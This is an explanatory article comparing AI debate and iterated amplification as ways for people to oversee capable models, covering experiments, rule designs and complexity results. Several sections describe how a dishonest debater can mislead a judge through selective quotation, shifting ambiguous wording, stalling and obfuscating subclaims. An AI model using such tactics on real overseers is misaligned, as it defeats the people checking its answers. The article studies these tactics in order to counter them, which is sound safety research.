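Debaters should be about as capable as models trained without safety measures, because otherwise developers will have a reason to avoid debate. A model might need extra capacity to argue well, beyond what it needs to know the answer. Irving and colleagues hope the loss of ability will be small, partly because looking for objections to one's own view is a good way to think. Debate also places no limits on the model's structure.

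### The MNIST experiment

In 2018, language models were too weak to debate in ordinary language, so Irving and colleagues tested the game on MNIST, a standard dataset of small images of handwritten digits. The players saw the whole image, while the judge saw only a few pixels.

The judge was an image-recognition network. Irving and colleagues trained one version to recognise digits from 4 pixels and another from 6, chosen at random from the pixels that weren't black. They then stopped training both versions so that neither could adapt to the game. On random pixels, the 4-pixel judge identified 48.2% of the digits correctly and the 6-pixel judge identified 59.4%.

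In the debate game, an honest player argued for the correct digit and a liar argued for a wrong one. They took turns revealing one pixel each until 4 or 6 were showing. Neither could fake a pixel, but each could choose the pixels that best supported its case. The judge then scored every digit based on the revealed pixels.

A program chose each player's moves by *tree search*, trying out possible continuations of the game and using the judge's scores to evaluate them. It ran 10,000 of these trials, or *rollouts*, for every move. The search had free access to the judge, so it could compute exactly how the judge would react. Because the players had this access and were not trained models, the experiment shows roughly what happens when both sides play very well, not what debaters would learn in training.

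Irving and colleagues ran two versions of the debate. With *precommitment*, the liar had to name a wrong digit before the first move and stick to it, and the player whose digit got the higher score won. The program played out all nine possible lies for each image, and the liar won if any of them succeeded. Without precommitment, the liar won if the judge gave its highest score to any wrong digit.

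The table gives the percentage of images on which the honest player won.

| Pixels | First to move | Without precommitment | With precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest player | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Average | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest player | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Average | 74.4% | 88.9% |

On average, debate beat random pixels in both versions. Precommitment raised the honest player's win rate by 25.5 percentage points with 4 pixels and by 14.5 with 6.

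Precommitment helps the honest player by letting it choose different pixels against each lie. If the liar claims the digit is a 7, the honest player can reveal pixels that a 7 would lack. Without precommitment, the liar can wait to see those pixels and then steer the judge toward another digit. Narrowing the judge's choice from ten digits to two would not help by itself, because the honest player had to beat all nine lies. If the pixels were the same in every game, a digit that beat its nine rivals one at a time would also have the highest score of all ten, so precommitment would make no difference.

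Precommitment also reduced the advantage of moving second. With 4 pixels, having the liar go first improved the honest player's result by 17.4 points without precommitment and by 2.9 points with it. Much of the benefit of moving second seems to come from being able to change one's claim.

The lies that still worked mostly involved the digits 8 and 9. It was easy, for example, to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because the players couldn't reveal black pixels. Most of a 5 fits inside an 8, and the clearest proof that it isn't an 8 is the empty space where an 8 would have another stroke, which the honest player knew about but couldn't show. Designers who limit what debaters can show may unintentionally make particular lies harder to refute.

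### Choosing who speaks first

The MNIST results suggest that moving second can help a debater. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) proves a similar result for a simplified game called feature debate. In this game, the question has a numerical answer, and the debaters take turns revealing facts, called features, to a judge who uses them to update an estimate. One debater wants a high estimate and the other a low one.

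Suppose each debater reveals one fact, and write *f*(*i*, *j*) for the judge's estimate after the high side reveals fact *i* and the low side reveals fact *j*. Under perfect play, the estimate is maxᵢ minⱼ *f*(*i*, *j*) if the high side goes first and minⱼ maxᵢ *f*(*i*, *j*) if it goes second.

max<sub>*i*</sub> min<sub>*j*</sub> *f*(*i*, *j*) ≤ min<sub>*j*</sub> max<sub>*i*</sub> *f*(*i*, *j*)

Both the high side and the low side do at least as well by going second, because each can then choose its fact after seeing the opponent's. Kovařík and Carey make the game fair by drawing the order at random. The best opening answers then lie between the two values. The true answer may still fall outside that range, so a fair order doesn't guarantee a true result.

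Irving and colleagues offer three other remedies:

- The debaters can make their statements at the same time, seeing only what both said in earlier rounds. This treats them equally, but the game may be noisier and harder to learn.
- The debaters can play twice and swap places, which doubles the judge's reading.
- The judge can give one side a few extra points, as Go players do to offset the first player's advantage. This needs a numerical score, and it isn't clear how to get good ones from people.

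*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* also found an advantage for the second speaker when language models debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) avoids this advantage by having both debaters write at the same time. It also swaps the order in which the judge sees the two arguments, since judges may favour an argument because of its position.

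### Admitting ignorance

Some questions are too hard for the debaters or would take too long to settle. If debaters could win only by giving a definite answer, they would respond to these questions with confident guesses that look just like knowledge. Irving and colleagues therefore want the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully defends that admission.

In the vacation example, Alice could say that Alaska and Bali are too different to rank. To win, Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that nothing about Alaska offsets. Irving and colleagues also describe a debate, limited to 100 moves, about who would win a long board game. Alice says the game can't be settled in 100 moves. The debaters then play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within the limit, Alice was wrong. Otherwise, Alice has shown that the answer depends on moves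 beyond the limit.

If the judge accepts claims of ignorance too easily, the best strategy will be to claim that nobody can know anything for certain. The designer would notice this, because the debates would stop producing answers. The opposite problem would be harder to notice, where debaters give definite answers to questions they should have declined and their opponents can't convince the judge that they should have declined.

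### Showing the judge part of a larger text

When the material is far too large for the judge to examine, such as a ten-gigapixel picture of the sky or the whole internet, the debaters can reveal small parts of it as they argue. They can do the same with a long answer, such as a 100-page report on economic policy. Revealing an answer in parts may also be safer, because one debater can warn the judge that it is harmful while most of it is still hidden.

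Debate works only if the debaters can't fake what they reveal. For example, they can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the usual arrangement in early experiments with language models. The debaters read a story, and the judge sees only short quotations that the debaters choose and the experimenters verify. A debater can still quote selectively, but the opponent can answer with another quotation.

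### The rule changes of 2020

Irving and colleagues left debates between people to later work. In *Writeup* (2020), Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report on debates they ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. One person honestly defended the correct answer to a physics puzzle, and another defended a wrong one. One puzzle was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The researchers wanted judges who didn't know the physics to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. When the debaters could write whatever they liked, even very able judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably choose the correct answer.

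#### Structured claims against evasion

The dishonest debater could avoid an awkward question by ignoring it or pretending not to understand it. In one debate, the honest debater asked what would happen if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater asked what that meant and then raised a different question. A dishonest debater could also frame the problem in a misleading way and fill in the details with claims that were each true, leaving the honest debater to argue within that framing.

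Barnes and colleagues divided the debate into rounds. Both debaters begin by simultaneously making an argument of two to four claims, within 250 characters. Each then writes objections to the other's argument, and the other must concede or challenge every objection. One of the challenged objections becomes the subject of the next round. The judge decides the debate based on the final round and uses the earlier ones only for context.

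This makes it harder to change the subject, but a set of true claims can still suggest a false conclusion. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe adding a question to each round about which answer is better, given the claims made so far. The honest debater can argue about that question instead of an individual claim.

#### Cross-examination against ambiguity

A dishonest debater could gain more from vague wording as each round became narrower. Suppose a debater says that there are five prime numbers up to 10, because there are three up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. There are actually four (2, 3, 5 and 7), because the debater has counted 5 twice. If the opponent disputes that there are two primes between 5 and 10, the debater says that the range includes 5, and if the opponent disputes the addition, the debater says that the range excludes 5.

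To prevent this, the program saves a copy of each debater whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is now under attack, so it can't pick the meaning that would help most. If it answers that the range excludes 5, the claim of two primes is false. If it answers that the range includes 5, the addition is wrong. The opponent can also ask several times and show the judge any contradiction between the answers.

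Nobody can save a copy of a person, so Barnes and colleagues suggested substitutes to use in human debates. For example, a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate can answer the question. Or, if an answer surprises the opponent, both players can go back to the original statement and continue from there.

Cross-examination may also make training less stable. A debater benefits if its copies agree with one another but the opponent can't predict their answers. This is hard to achieve because the opponent is a copy too. Barnes and colleagues think the resulting game has no equilibrium, which is a serious concern because debate relies on training to find one.

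#### A charge against stalling

The debaters know more than the judge about where an argument is weak, so they should choose what the next round is about. But if the debater who chooses is picked at random, the dishonest one can return to the same question whenever it is picked, and the debate may never reach a point that the judge can settle. Barnes told Filan that this is as bad as letting the dishonest debater win, because a method that keeps producing draws is useless.

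Barnes and Christiano make a debater give up a small part of its score to choose the next topic. If only one debater is willing, that debater chooses. If both are, the program picks one at random, and if neither is, the debate ends.

If a win is worth 1 point and each choice deducts 0.05, an honest debater who needs four choices to reach the opponent's mistake loses 0.2 points and finishes with 0.8. A dishonest debater can make the same number of choices, but if the honest argument contains no mistake, the dishonest debater never wins the point needed to offset the deductions.

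#### Scoring for uncertain claims

Barnes and Christiano also changed how debaters earn points for claims about probability. Suppose the honest debater correctly gives a claim a 98% chance of being true, and the dishonest debater gives it 99.99%. If the debater whose estimate is closer to the actual outcome wins, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time.

A *proper scoring rule* fixes this by giving the best average score to the correct probability. Under one such rule, a debater's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The honest debater then averages −0.098 and the dishonest one −0.184, because the rare misses lower the dishonest debater's average so much. This works only if the debaters maximise their average score instead of their chance of winning.

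Barnes and Christiano had no fix for long arguments in which neither debater could locate the error.

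## Who chooses the subquestions

Debate and amplification differ in who decides which part of a long argument to look at next. In debate the opponent decides, while in amplification a person or a model that imitates a person does. This difference affects which errors each scheme can detect.

### The roles side by side

Irving and colleagues compare the schemes by dividing amplification into three roles. The *Answerer* answers a question directly, the *Questioner* breaks it into subquestions, and the *Checker* combines the subanswers into a final answer. In the 2018 experiments, X was the Answerer and H' was both the Questioner and the Checker. Irving and colleagues separate those two roles so that a designer can change how the Questioner is trained without changing the Checker.

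| Job | In amplification | In debate |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the top question | The Answerer, which learns to match the combined answer | A debater, who learns to win |
| Decide what to look at next | The Questioner, which learns from subquestions that people asked | The opponent, who earns a reward for exposing a flaw |
| Answer the subquestion | A separate copy of the Answerer | The debater who gave the top answer |
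| Settle the result | The Checker, which learns from how people combine subanswers | The judge, or a model that predicts the judge's verdicts |

The Checker and the judge do similar work, and people set the standard for both. The Questioner and the opponent have less in common. The Questioner learns to ask what a person would ask, whereas the opponent wins when the judge rejects the other side's answer. Training therefore pushes the opponent toward whatever subquestion is most likely to cause a rejection, even one that no person would have thought of.

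Debate works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie in front of a human judge. Basic amplification demands more of people, because they must think of the question that exposes a lie as well as understand the answer. It works only if lying is harder than questioning a lie in this way.

Irving gave the Future of Life Institute an example from hiring. Social scientists answered job advertisements with pairs of résumés that were identical except that one name sounded white and the other sounded black. The white-sounding names got significantly more callbacks. Suppose a group of people uses amplification to decide whether an applicant is suitable. None of them wants to discriminate or realizes that they might. They ask about her education and experience, and a little bias enters each answer. Irving argues that the human's list of subquestions has to be complete, and this list doesn't include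 whether her name influenced them. A deeper tree wouldn't help if everyone further down also failed to consider that question. In a debate, the opponent could tell the judge that the applicant's name may be influencing the decision.

The judge would still have to accept the criticism. Irving and colleagues worry about *belief bias*, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion fits one's existing beliefs. A judge who would never have raised the question herself might also dismiss it when a debater raises it.

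### Independent copies and committed debaters

The schemes also differ in who answers a subquestion. Suppose the top question is which of two transit designs is better, and the subquestion is how much the first design will cost to build. In amplification, the subquestion goes to a copy of X, which Christiano and colleagues train only to solve the problem it is given. The copy gets no reward if the first design wins, and its input may not mention the comparison.

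In a May 2018 online discussion of the debate proposal by Irving and colleagues, Christiano compared what the two schemes require of subanswers. In amplification, a subanswer has to meet the same standard as it would if its subquestion were the top question. In debate, a debater's subanswer has to support one of the original answers or fit into a coherent story with it.

A debater who favours the first design therefore gains from a low estimate. If careful estimates range from 350 to 450 million dollars, the debater can say 360 million, and the opponent may be unable to prove that figure wrong. The opponent limits how far a debater can slant a subanswer only to the extent that it can expose the slant to the judge.

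Errors in the answers to subquestions also add up when they all go in the same direction. Suppose the total cost has five parts of 100 million dollars each. If five copies of X each miss by 10 million, too high or too low at random, their errors partly cancel and the total is typically off by about 22 million. A debater who slants all five parts by 10 million in the same direction shifts the total by 50 million. Separate copies lose this advantage if they share a bias, which is quite possible because they are all the same model.

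A debater can also slant an answer by changing the meaning of a vague phrase depending on which step is being challenged, as Barnes and colleagues found in their physics debates. An independent copy of X has no incentive to do this, but it might still misunderstand what H meant by a phrase.

Cross-examination gives debate some of the same protection, because the saved copy of a debater answers without knowing which step the opponent is challenging, although the copy is still defending one side.

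The motive to slant the choice of subquestions comes from how the designer assigns rewards. The variant of debate that uses a new pair of agents at each step therefore removes this motive, unless all the agents on one side receive the same score, in which case the variant is again the ordinary two-player game.

When people stand in for the models, keeping their work independent takes many people. Barnes told AXRP that simulating a tree with 30 points takes 30 people, because the people at different points aren't supposed to know the whole context. A debate about the same tree takes two debaters and a judge.

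### One wrong leaf among 1,024

In the 2018 discussion, Christiano wrote that he saw debate mainly as a better way to choose which subquestions to train on. A strategic debater could steer toward an error deep in the tree that training by amplification may never visit. He said this had been his main argument for debate in 2015.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this kind of steering with a debate about how many primes there are below some limit. For example, the range might be the 1,024 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. Anyone can check whether one of them is prime, but an exact count depends on all of them. The question tree halves the range repeatedly. After ten rounds of halving, each range contains a single number, so the tree has depth 10 and 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 leaves.

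The correct count is 172. Suppose Alice says 173 because she counts 1,001, which looks prime but equals 7 × 11 × 13. The debate then goes as follows:

1. Alice has to give a count for each half. The correct counts are 97 and 75, so she says 97 and 76 to reach her total.
2. Bob knows that the count for the upper half is wrong, so he chooses that half.
3. Alice splits it again and says 38 and 38. The second count should be 37, so Bob chooses the upper part again.
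4. After ten choices by Bob, the only number left is 1,001. The judge divides it by 7 and Alice loses.

The judge has added a few pairs of numbers and checked one number for primality. If Alice had said 172, she could have given correct counts at every step, and Bob could not have beaten her whatever he chose.

Now suppose that nobody steers and a coin flip decides each of the ten choices. The path reaches 1,001 only once in 1,024 tries. The chance that at least one of *n* random paths reaches it is

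1 − (1,023/1,024)<sup>*n*</sup>

About 710 random paths give a 50% chance of success, and about 3,070 give a 95% chance, while Bob needs only one path. The gap widens quickly with depth. In a tree with 20 levels, Bob needs 20 choices, while random sampling needs more than three million paths for a 95% chance.

In amplification, the training program draws single questions instead of following paths, but an error can stay hidden for the same reason. When the program draws a question that leads H to check 1,001 herself, X gets the correct answer to train on. Until then, X may go on treating 1,001 as prime, and its counts for larger ranges may include the mistake. Practice on the larger ranges won't correct it, because H gets those totals by adding up X's counts. Even if the designer makes sure that the set of training questions covers every number, the program may still never draw a question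 that would correct the error.

Bob sees the result of his first choice only nine choices later, so he has to learn from the final verdict which early choices lead to a win. Christiano made this a condition of his argument, which requires debaters to treat the entire debate as a single reinforcement-learning problem.

### When the opponent's choice helps less

The example assumes an isolated error, but a model's errors usually aren't isolated. If X mistakes ten of the 1,024 numbers for primes for the same reason, about 305 random paths give a 95% chance of reaching at least one, and correcting that one may correct the others. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that the hope for amplification is that a model which sees only a small part of the tree will generalise to the rest. Debate has its clearest advantage on rare errors that resemble nothing else in the training data, and on deliberate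 lies, which a liar can put where people are least likely to look.

Bob also has to know that 1,001 isn't prime. Alice and Bob are copies of one model, so if the model has never noticed the factor of 7, Bob sees nothing to attack. Barnes told AXRP that debate is meant to bring out what a model knows and won't help when the model doesn't know something. Her example was a robot that walks off a cliff because it doesn't know what a cliff is. Random checks by a person are better for catching a mistake that both debaters share, because the person can find an error that neither copy was looking for.

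The counting game also fixes how each question splits, and leaves Bob only the choice of which half to examine. In most debates, someone has to choose the split too. In the formal model used by Li and colleagues, a debater proposes the split during the debate and loses immediately if a fixed rule finds it unacceptable. But an acceptable split can still hide a flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) points out that a dishonest debater can break an easy question into subclaims so hard that the opponent can't find the false one, even if he knows there is one.

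Bob's advantage depends on his making every choice. If a coin flip decided at each level whether Alice or Bob chose the half, Alice would pick a half she had counted correctly whenever she got to choose, and Bob could no longer reach her mistake. He would win only if the coin favoured him ten times in a row, a 1 in 1,024 chance. A skilled opponent who makes only half the choices therefore does no better here than a random path. In their 2019 rules, Barnes and colleagues hadn't settled who should choose the next round's topic, so they cautiously let the dishonest debater choose. Barnes and Christiano later added a small penalty for choosing a topic, which discourages diversions like Alice's.

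An opponent who chooses well can also make a good answer look bad. Wei Dai, a cryptography expert who writes about AI alignment, raised this objection in the 2018 discussion. Suppose Alice supports an answer with ten weak pieces of evidence and states how confident she is in each. She is honest but has limited time, so her stated confidence is too high about as often as it is too low. Bob picks five of the ten, spends twice as long on each as Alice did, and attacks the one she has overstated most. If her errors are independent, the chance that she has overstated none of the five is 1 in 32, so Bob nearly always has a target. Answers that rest on many weak pieces of evidence would tend to lose, even when Alice has weighed the evidence as well as anyone could. Christiano was relatively optimistic that some mechanism could fix this. He also suggested training a model to predict how a debate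 on each subquestion would turn out, as in amplification, and suspected that this would be a good idea in practice. The Questioner in amplification has no motive to choose subquestions the way Bob does, because it is not rewarded for making an answer look bad.

### The cryptosystem question

Irving suggested in the same discussion that a person might struggle to ask the subquestion that reveals a flaw in an amplification tree. Wei Dai tested the idea on designing a strong cryptosystem, a method of scrambling messages so that outsiders can't read them. One subtask is trying to break each proposed design. If X learns by supervised learning, the overseer has to supply a tree of subquestions that leads to an attack. She would apparently have to be an expert codebreaker, and even then she could find only known kinds of attack, unless she could use amplification to invent new ones. In debate, or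 in amplification with reinforcement learning, she would only have to recognise a successful attack. This seems much easier, since an attacker can prove success by reading out a secret message.

Christiano replied that he didn't see why building the tree would take an expert. Amplification can copy trial and error at about the same computational cost as reinforcement learning. The overseer breaks the task of attacking a design into these steps:

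1. Ask X for an attack.
2. Ask X for another attack.
3. Generate a random candidate.
4. Evaluate all three and keep the best.

None of the steps requires her to know how codebreaking works. Suppose each of X's attempts succeeds 10% of the time, independently of the others, and the random candidate never works. The chance that at least one of X's two attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9<sup>2</sup>, or 19%. If X learned to match each round's rate perfectly, the next two rounds would reach 34% and 57%. The random candidate matters mainly at the beginning, when X has nothing useful to suggest. The shortest-path task in the 2018 experiments used a similar method.

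Christiano warned that breaking the task down this way is dangerous in the same way as reinforcement learning. X learns to produce whatever scores best in step 4, and nothing in the tree controls how it finds candidates. If the task is to design a cryptosystem instead of attacking one, the highest-scoring candidate could have a weakness that the evaluation missed, because the overseer can recognise a working attack more easily than she can recognise that no attack exists.

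He therefore wanted a different breakdown that wouldn't risk training the model to pursue unintended goals. He saw no reason why this should require an expert codebreaker either, but he gave no example of such a breakdown. He also accepted that some problems have no internal structure to exploit, which leaves only trial and error. In those cases, amplification would have to make the trial and error itself safe, through how the model generates candidates, how the overseer evaluates them, or something more complicated.

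His reply answers Wei Dai's question about ability, because a person who knows nothing about codebreaking can still supervise a search for attacks. But in this breakdown she no longer chooses subquestions that explain how to solve the problem. She asks the model to solve it and only picks a winner, much like a judge in debate. Amplification can match debate here only by giving up some of the step-by-step human guidance that was supposed to make it safer.

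### Asking the model what to ask

The person in amplification doesn't have to think of every subquestion alone. The person drives amplification and the debaters drive debate, but Christiano considered this difference incidental because a person can always ask the model, "What subquestion should I ask next?" Christiano and colleagues likewise expect that people might delegate the choice of subquestions to X once it is very sophisticated. In the hiring example, X could suggest asking whether the applicant's name has influenced anyone.

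How much X's suggestions help depends on how X learned to make them. Under supervised learning, X imitates what a person working with X would suggest, so if nobody in the tree ever brings up the applicant's name, X has no example to learn from. People can partly compensate by asking general questions, such as "What might be biasing us here?", which may lead X to the right suggestion in cases they hadn't foreseen.

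Training X with reinforcement learning makes it more like a debater. In the setup Christiano described, X gives two answers to a question, and a person decides which is better with the help of further subquestions. If the question is what to ask next, X suggests two subquestions and the person has to recognise the better one, which is easier than thinking of it. She could also try both and see which changes her mind. This removes most of debate's advantage in coming up with a good subquestion at any single point in the tree.

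Letting X suggest subquestions has little effect on which questions the model trains on. Suppose X has told H that there are 76 primes in the upper half of the range, and H asks where the count might be wrong. Even if X correctly suggests looking at the numbers from 768 upward, the training example ends after a fixed number of subquestions, and the program ignores the suggestion when it draws its next question. To reach 1,001, the designer would have to make the program follow such suggestions down all ten levels and train X on the questions along the way. X would also need an incentive to point out the weakest part of its own answer, which the designer could provide by training the Questioner as an adversary.

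Letting the model choose the subquestions also gives it some influence over what counts as a good answer, because amplification defines a good answer only by how people split up questions and combine the replies. If the hiring group let X choose all their subquestions, its choices would partly determine what makes someone a good applicant, so the group would need to examine its suggestions as carefully as its answers.

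## How wide and how deep the tree must be

A person who combines subanswers can read only a few at a time, so the branching factor in amplification is small, and a question with many possible answers needs a deep tree. A debater can search through far more replies than a person could read, so a debate on the same question may need only two levels. In the 2018 discussion, Irving said that debates have depth O(1) and amplification trees have depth O(log *n*), where *n* is the number of options. This means that the depth of a debate stays under a fixed limit however large *n* gets, while an amplification tree deepens by roughly the same amount each time *n* doubles.

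### Choosing among 1,024 destinations

Irving and colleagues make the claim about choosing a vacation. Suppose there are 1,024 destinations, and a person can reliably pick the better of any two.

In amplification, to find the best of 1,024 destinations, H asks X for the best of each half, then compares the two. X learned to answer questions about 512 destinations from examples that split them into two groups of 256, and so on down to pairs. The tree has 10 levels, since 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024, and 1,023 comparisons, since each comparison eliminates one destination and only one can remain. If H could compare five destinations at once, 5 levels and 256 comparisons would be enough.

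Splitting the question differently doesn't avoid this growth. A tree with branching factor *b* and depth *d* has at most *b*<sup>*d*</sup> leaves. Any of the *n* destinations could be the best, so each has to appear at some leaf. This gives

*b*<sup>*d*</sup> ≥ *n*, and therefore *d* ≥ log *n* / log *b*

To finish in two levels, H would have to compare 32 destinations at once. With a million destinations, she would have to compare 1,000 at once.

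Debate needs only two opening answers and one comparison, because Bob can beat any destination except the best by naming a better one. This would still be true with a million destinations. The tree of possible debates is wide, with 1,023 possible replies to each answer Alice could give, but the judge sees only one reply.

Bob still has to search the 1,023 other places for one better than Alice's choice. Amplification spreads this work over ten levels of practice. No single training example takes much computation, but X can't learn to pick the best of 1,024 until it can pick the best of 512.

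### When the opponent finds nothing better

The two-level debate works only if Bob can find a better destination whenever one exists. Irving (2019) uses black swans to illustrate the problem in *Safety at OpenAI*, a set of slides for a talk. Alice says there are none, because otherwise Bob could find one. Bob replies that he can't find one but they may still exist. Alice wins under the idealised rules because Bob has produced no counterexample. Irving calls this result nonsense for some questions.

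The better Bob is at searching, the more his failure to find a better destination supports Alice's choice. Suppose the judge initially gives Alice's destination a 50% chance of being the best. If Bob would find a better one 90% of the time when one exists, his failure raises that chance to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 91%. If he would find it only 10% of the time, the chance rises to just 53%. Self-play doesn't solve this, because two equally strong debaters may be equally bad at finding counterexamples.

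Irving lists several ways to teach a model how much evidence a failed search provides, and finds a limitation in most of them. A model could search for *n* steps and then for 2*n*, to learn how often the shorter search misses something. This helps only with counterexamples that are slightly out of reach. A model could also practise on easy questions with known answers and apply what it learned to hard ones, which Irving calls "sketchy". Or the debaters could argue about whether anyone could find a counterexample. Bob might point out that swans are small and the world is large, but often no such argument is available and the outcome depends entirely on Bob's own ability.

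Irving and colleagues point out that debate also loses its advantage if the designer trains amplification's Questioner adversarially. When the Answerer says "Alaska", this Questioner earns a reward for asking a subquestion that leads the Checker to reject the answer, such as whether Bali would be better. Amplification then also needs only two levels. The reduction in depth comes from training one model to look for flaws in another's answer, which is standard in debate but not in basic amplification.

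### Questions that take debate many rounds

A debate about the best destination can be short because one counterexample refutes a wrong answer. A wrong count can't be refuted this way. There are 82,025 primes among the first 2<sup>20</sup> = 1,048,576 whole numbers, starting from 0. If Alice says there are 82,026, Bob can't prove her wrong by naming a single number.

Bob can still win by repeated halving, as in the debate about 1,024 numbers, but he now needs 20 rounds to reach a single number. By then the judge has added 20 pairs of counts and tested one number for primality, instead of testing more than a million. The debate is still as deep as the amplification tree for the same question.

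Wider splits would shorten the debate. If Alice gave 32 counts in each round, four rounds would be enough, since 32<sup>4</sup> = 1,048,576, but the judge would have to add 32 numbers each time. She has to see all the parts to know that they add up to the total, whereas in the destination debate she never had to look at the options that Bob rejected. Debate therefore faces the same trade-off between width and depth here as amplification does.

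#### Averages and random samples

Irving and colleagues note that averages over large data sets also need at least logarithmic depth. In his slides, Irving asks for the average height of all seven billion people then alive. If the judge can check only individual heights, the debate takes about 33 halvings of the population. The debaters also need to know the average height of every group that comes up and to describe each group in a way the judge can understand.

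Halving also assumes that a wrong total must contain a wrong part, which holds for simple operations such as addition. Irving and colleagues are unsure whether it holds when a debater summarises different kinds of evidence, since the summary could weigh them badly even if it describes each one correctly.

For averages, Irving suggests a shorter game that uses chance. Alice states an average, the program picks a random person, and Alice loses points equal to the square of her error. If she says 1.6 metres and the person is 1.5 metres tall, she loses 0.01 points. For a stated average *a* and a random height *h*, her expected loss is

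E[(*h* − *a*)<sup>2</sup>] = Var(*h*) + (E[*h*] − *a*)<sup>2</sup>

The variance, Var(*h*), doesn't depend on what she says, so her best choice is the true average, E[*h*]. The depth no longer depends on the number of people. But the training signal is weak. If heights have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, an error of one centimetre only raises Alice's expected loss from 0.0100 to 0.0101, so a model would need many random draws to learn the difference. The designer also has to make sure no debater can influence the draw.

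#### Simulations

Debaters can also use halving to check a long simulation. Alice gives the state at the end and at the midpoint, Bob picks the half he considers wrong, and they repeat this on that half until they have narrowed the dispute to a single step. Checking a simulation of a trillion steps this way takes about 40 rounds.

Irving and colleagues warn that this fails if the steps involve chance. Suppose Alice simulates 1,000 coin flips and reports that all came up heads. The whole run is almost impossible, but Bob can't find a step to attack because each flip is plausible on its own. The designer could fix the random numbers in advance to make every step predictable again. Irving and colleagues doubt that real models could learn to play this version, especially if small changes in the simulated system have large effects. Bob could sometimes point to a statistic that looks wrong, such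 as the share of heads, but they don't believe a suitable statistic always exists.

#### One long statement and one objection

A debate can also have few rounds if one statement is very long and the judge reads only a small part of it. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) study how many bits (0s and 1s) a judge has to read from the transcript and the original input.

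To count primes this way, Alice writes down her verdict on every number and the count for every range in the halving tree, about two million entries. Bob names one entry that he says is wrong, which takes 21 bits because 2<sup>21</sup> is just over two million. The judge reads his choice, then checks either one addition or one number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this cross-examination. Barnes and colleagues use the same name for a method that involves saved copies, which this one doesn't.

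This saves the judge the most reading when the chain of reasoning is long. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a computation as a *circuit*, a network of simple operations that each combine two bits. Suppose a circuit has a million operations and is 1,000 levels deep. If the debaters follow one path through it from the output back to an input, the judge may have to read 1,001 bits. If Alice writes out every result and Bob points to an error, the judge reads about 23 bits, 20 to find the operation and 3 to check it.

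Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a judge can decide any question that debate can decide efficiently by reading a number of bits proportional to log *n*, where *n* is now the length of the input. They also show that she can't manage with far fewer. After each bit, she can choose between two places to look next, so a judge who reads *k* bits can use at most 2<sup>*k*</sup> different places. If the answer can depend on any of a million bits, she has to read about 20.

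The logarithm therefore appears in the destination debate too. Naming one of 1,024 places takes 10 bits, but people read "Bali" at a glance, so the 10 bits count as one step. The result about reading is useful because human attention is scarce, but it assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, and Alice's statement can be as long as the entire computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models need so little reading.

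### From a fixed number of turns to PSPACE

Complexity theory describes these differences in tree depth more generally. Here *H*, the fast algorithm that stands in for the judge, takes a question *q* and the debaters' statements and returns yes or no. Alice wants a yes and Bob wants a no. The symbol ∃*x* means "there is an *x*", and ∀*y* means "for every *y*".

| Number of statements | The answer is yes if | Problems that perfect play can solve |
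|---|---|---|
| None | *H*(*q*) | P |
| One | ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*) | NP |
| Two | ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) | Σ<sub>2</sub>P |
| A fixed number *n* | ∃*x*<sub>1</sub> ∀*x*<sub>2</sub> ∃*x*<sub>3</sub> … *H*(*q*, *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*n*</sub>) | Σ<sub>*n*</sub>P |
| A number that grows polynomially with the length of *q* | The same pattern, continued | PSPACE |

The classes Σ<sub>*n*</sub>P are levels of the *polynomial hierarchy*. The destination debate has the form on the third line, because the question is whether there is a destination *x* such that, for every other destination *y*, the judge ranks *x* at least as high. The prime-counting debate belongs on the last line. A range of 2<sup>*m*</sup> numbers takes *m* rounds, and *m* is roughly the number of binary digits in the upper limit, so the number of rounds grows with the length of the question.

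Irving and colleagues' theorem covers the last line. For every problem in PSPACE, the designer can choose a fast judge so that perfect play gives the correct answer after a polynomial number of statements. Halving also explains this result. If everything in a computer's memory fits into *m* bits, the computer has at most 2<sup>*m*</sup> possible states. A computation that finishes can't return to an earlier state, because it would then repeat forever. It therefore finishes within 2<sup>*m*</sup> steps, and the debaters can narrow a disagreement about it to one step in about *m* rounds. With 100 bits of memory, a computation can last more than 10<sup>30</sup> steps, but the debate takes about 100 rounds.

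Amplification reaches PSPACE through recursion. H can take any position in such a debate and ask X who would win after each possible next move. If it is Alice's turn, she wins if at least one move leads to a win for her, and if it is Bob's turn, she wins only if every move does. When the moves are single bits, H needs two subquestions at each level. A debate with two statements of 100 bits each then becomes a recursion 200 levels deep. The equivalence ignores the difference between 2 statements and 200 levels because both count as polynomial.

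At a fixed depth, the two schemes are no longer equally powerful. In the slides, Irving puts debate with *n* steps at Σ<sub>*n*</sub>P and amplification with *n* steps at P. If H asks 100 subquestions at each of three levels, the tree has a million leaves, and a fast algorithm could work through all of them without a model's help. In a debate, each 100-bit statement is one of 2<sup>100</sup> possibilities, too many for any algorithm to try one by one.

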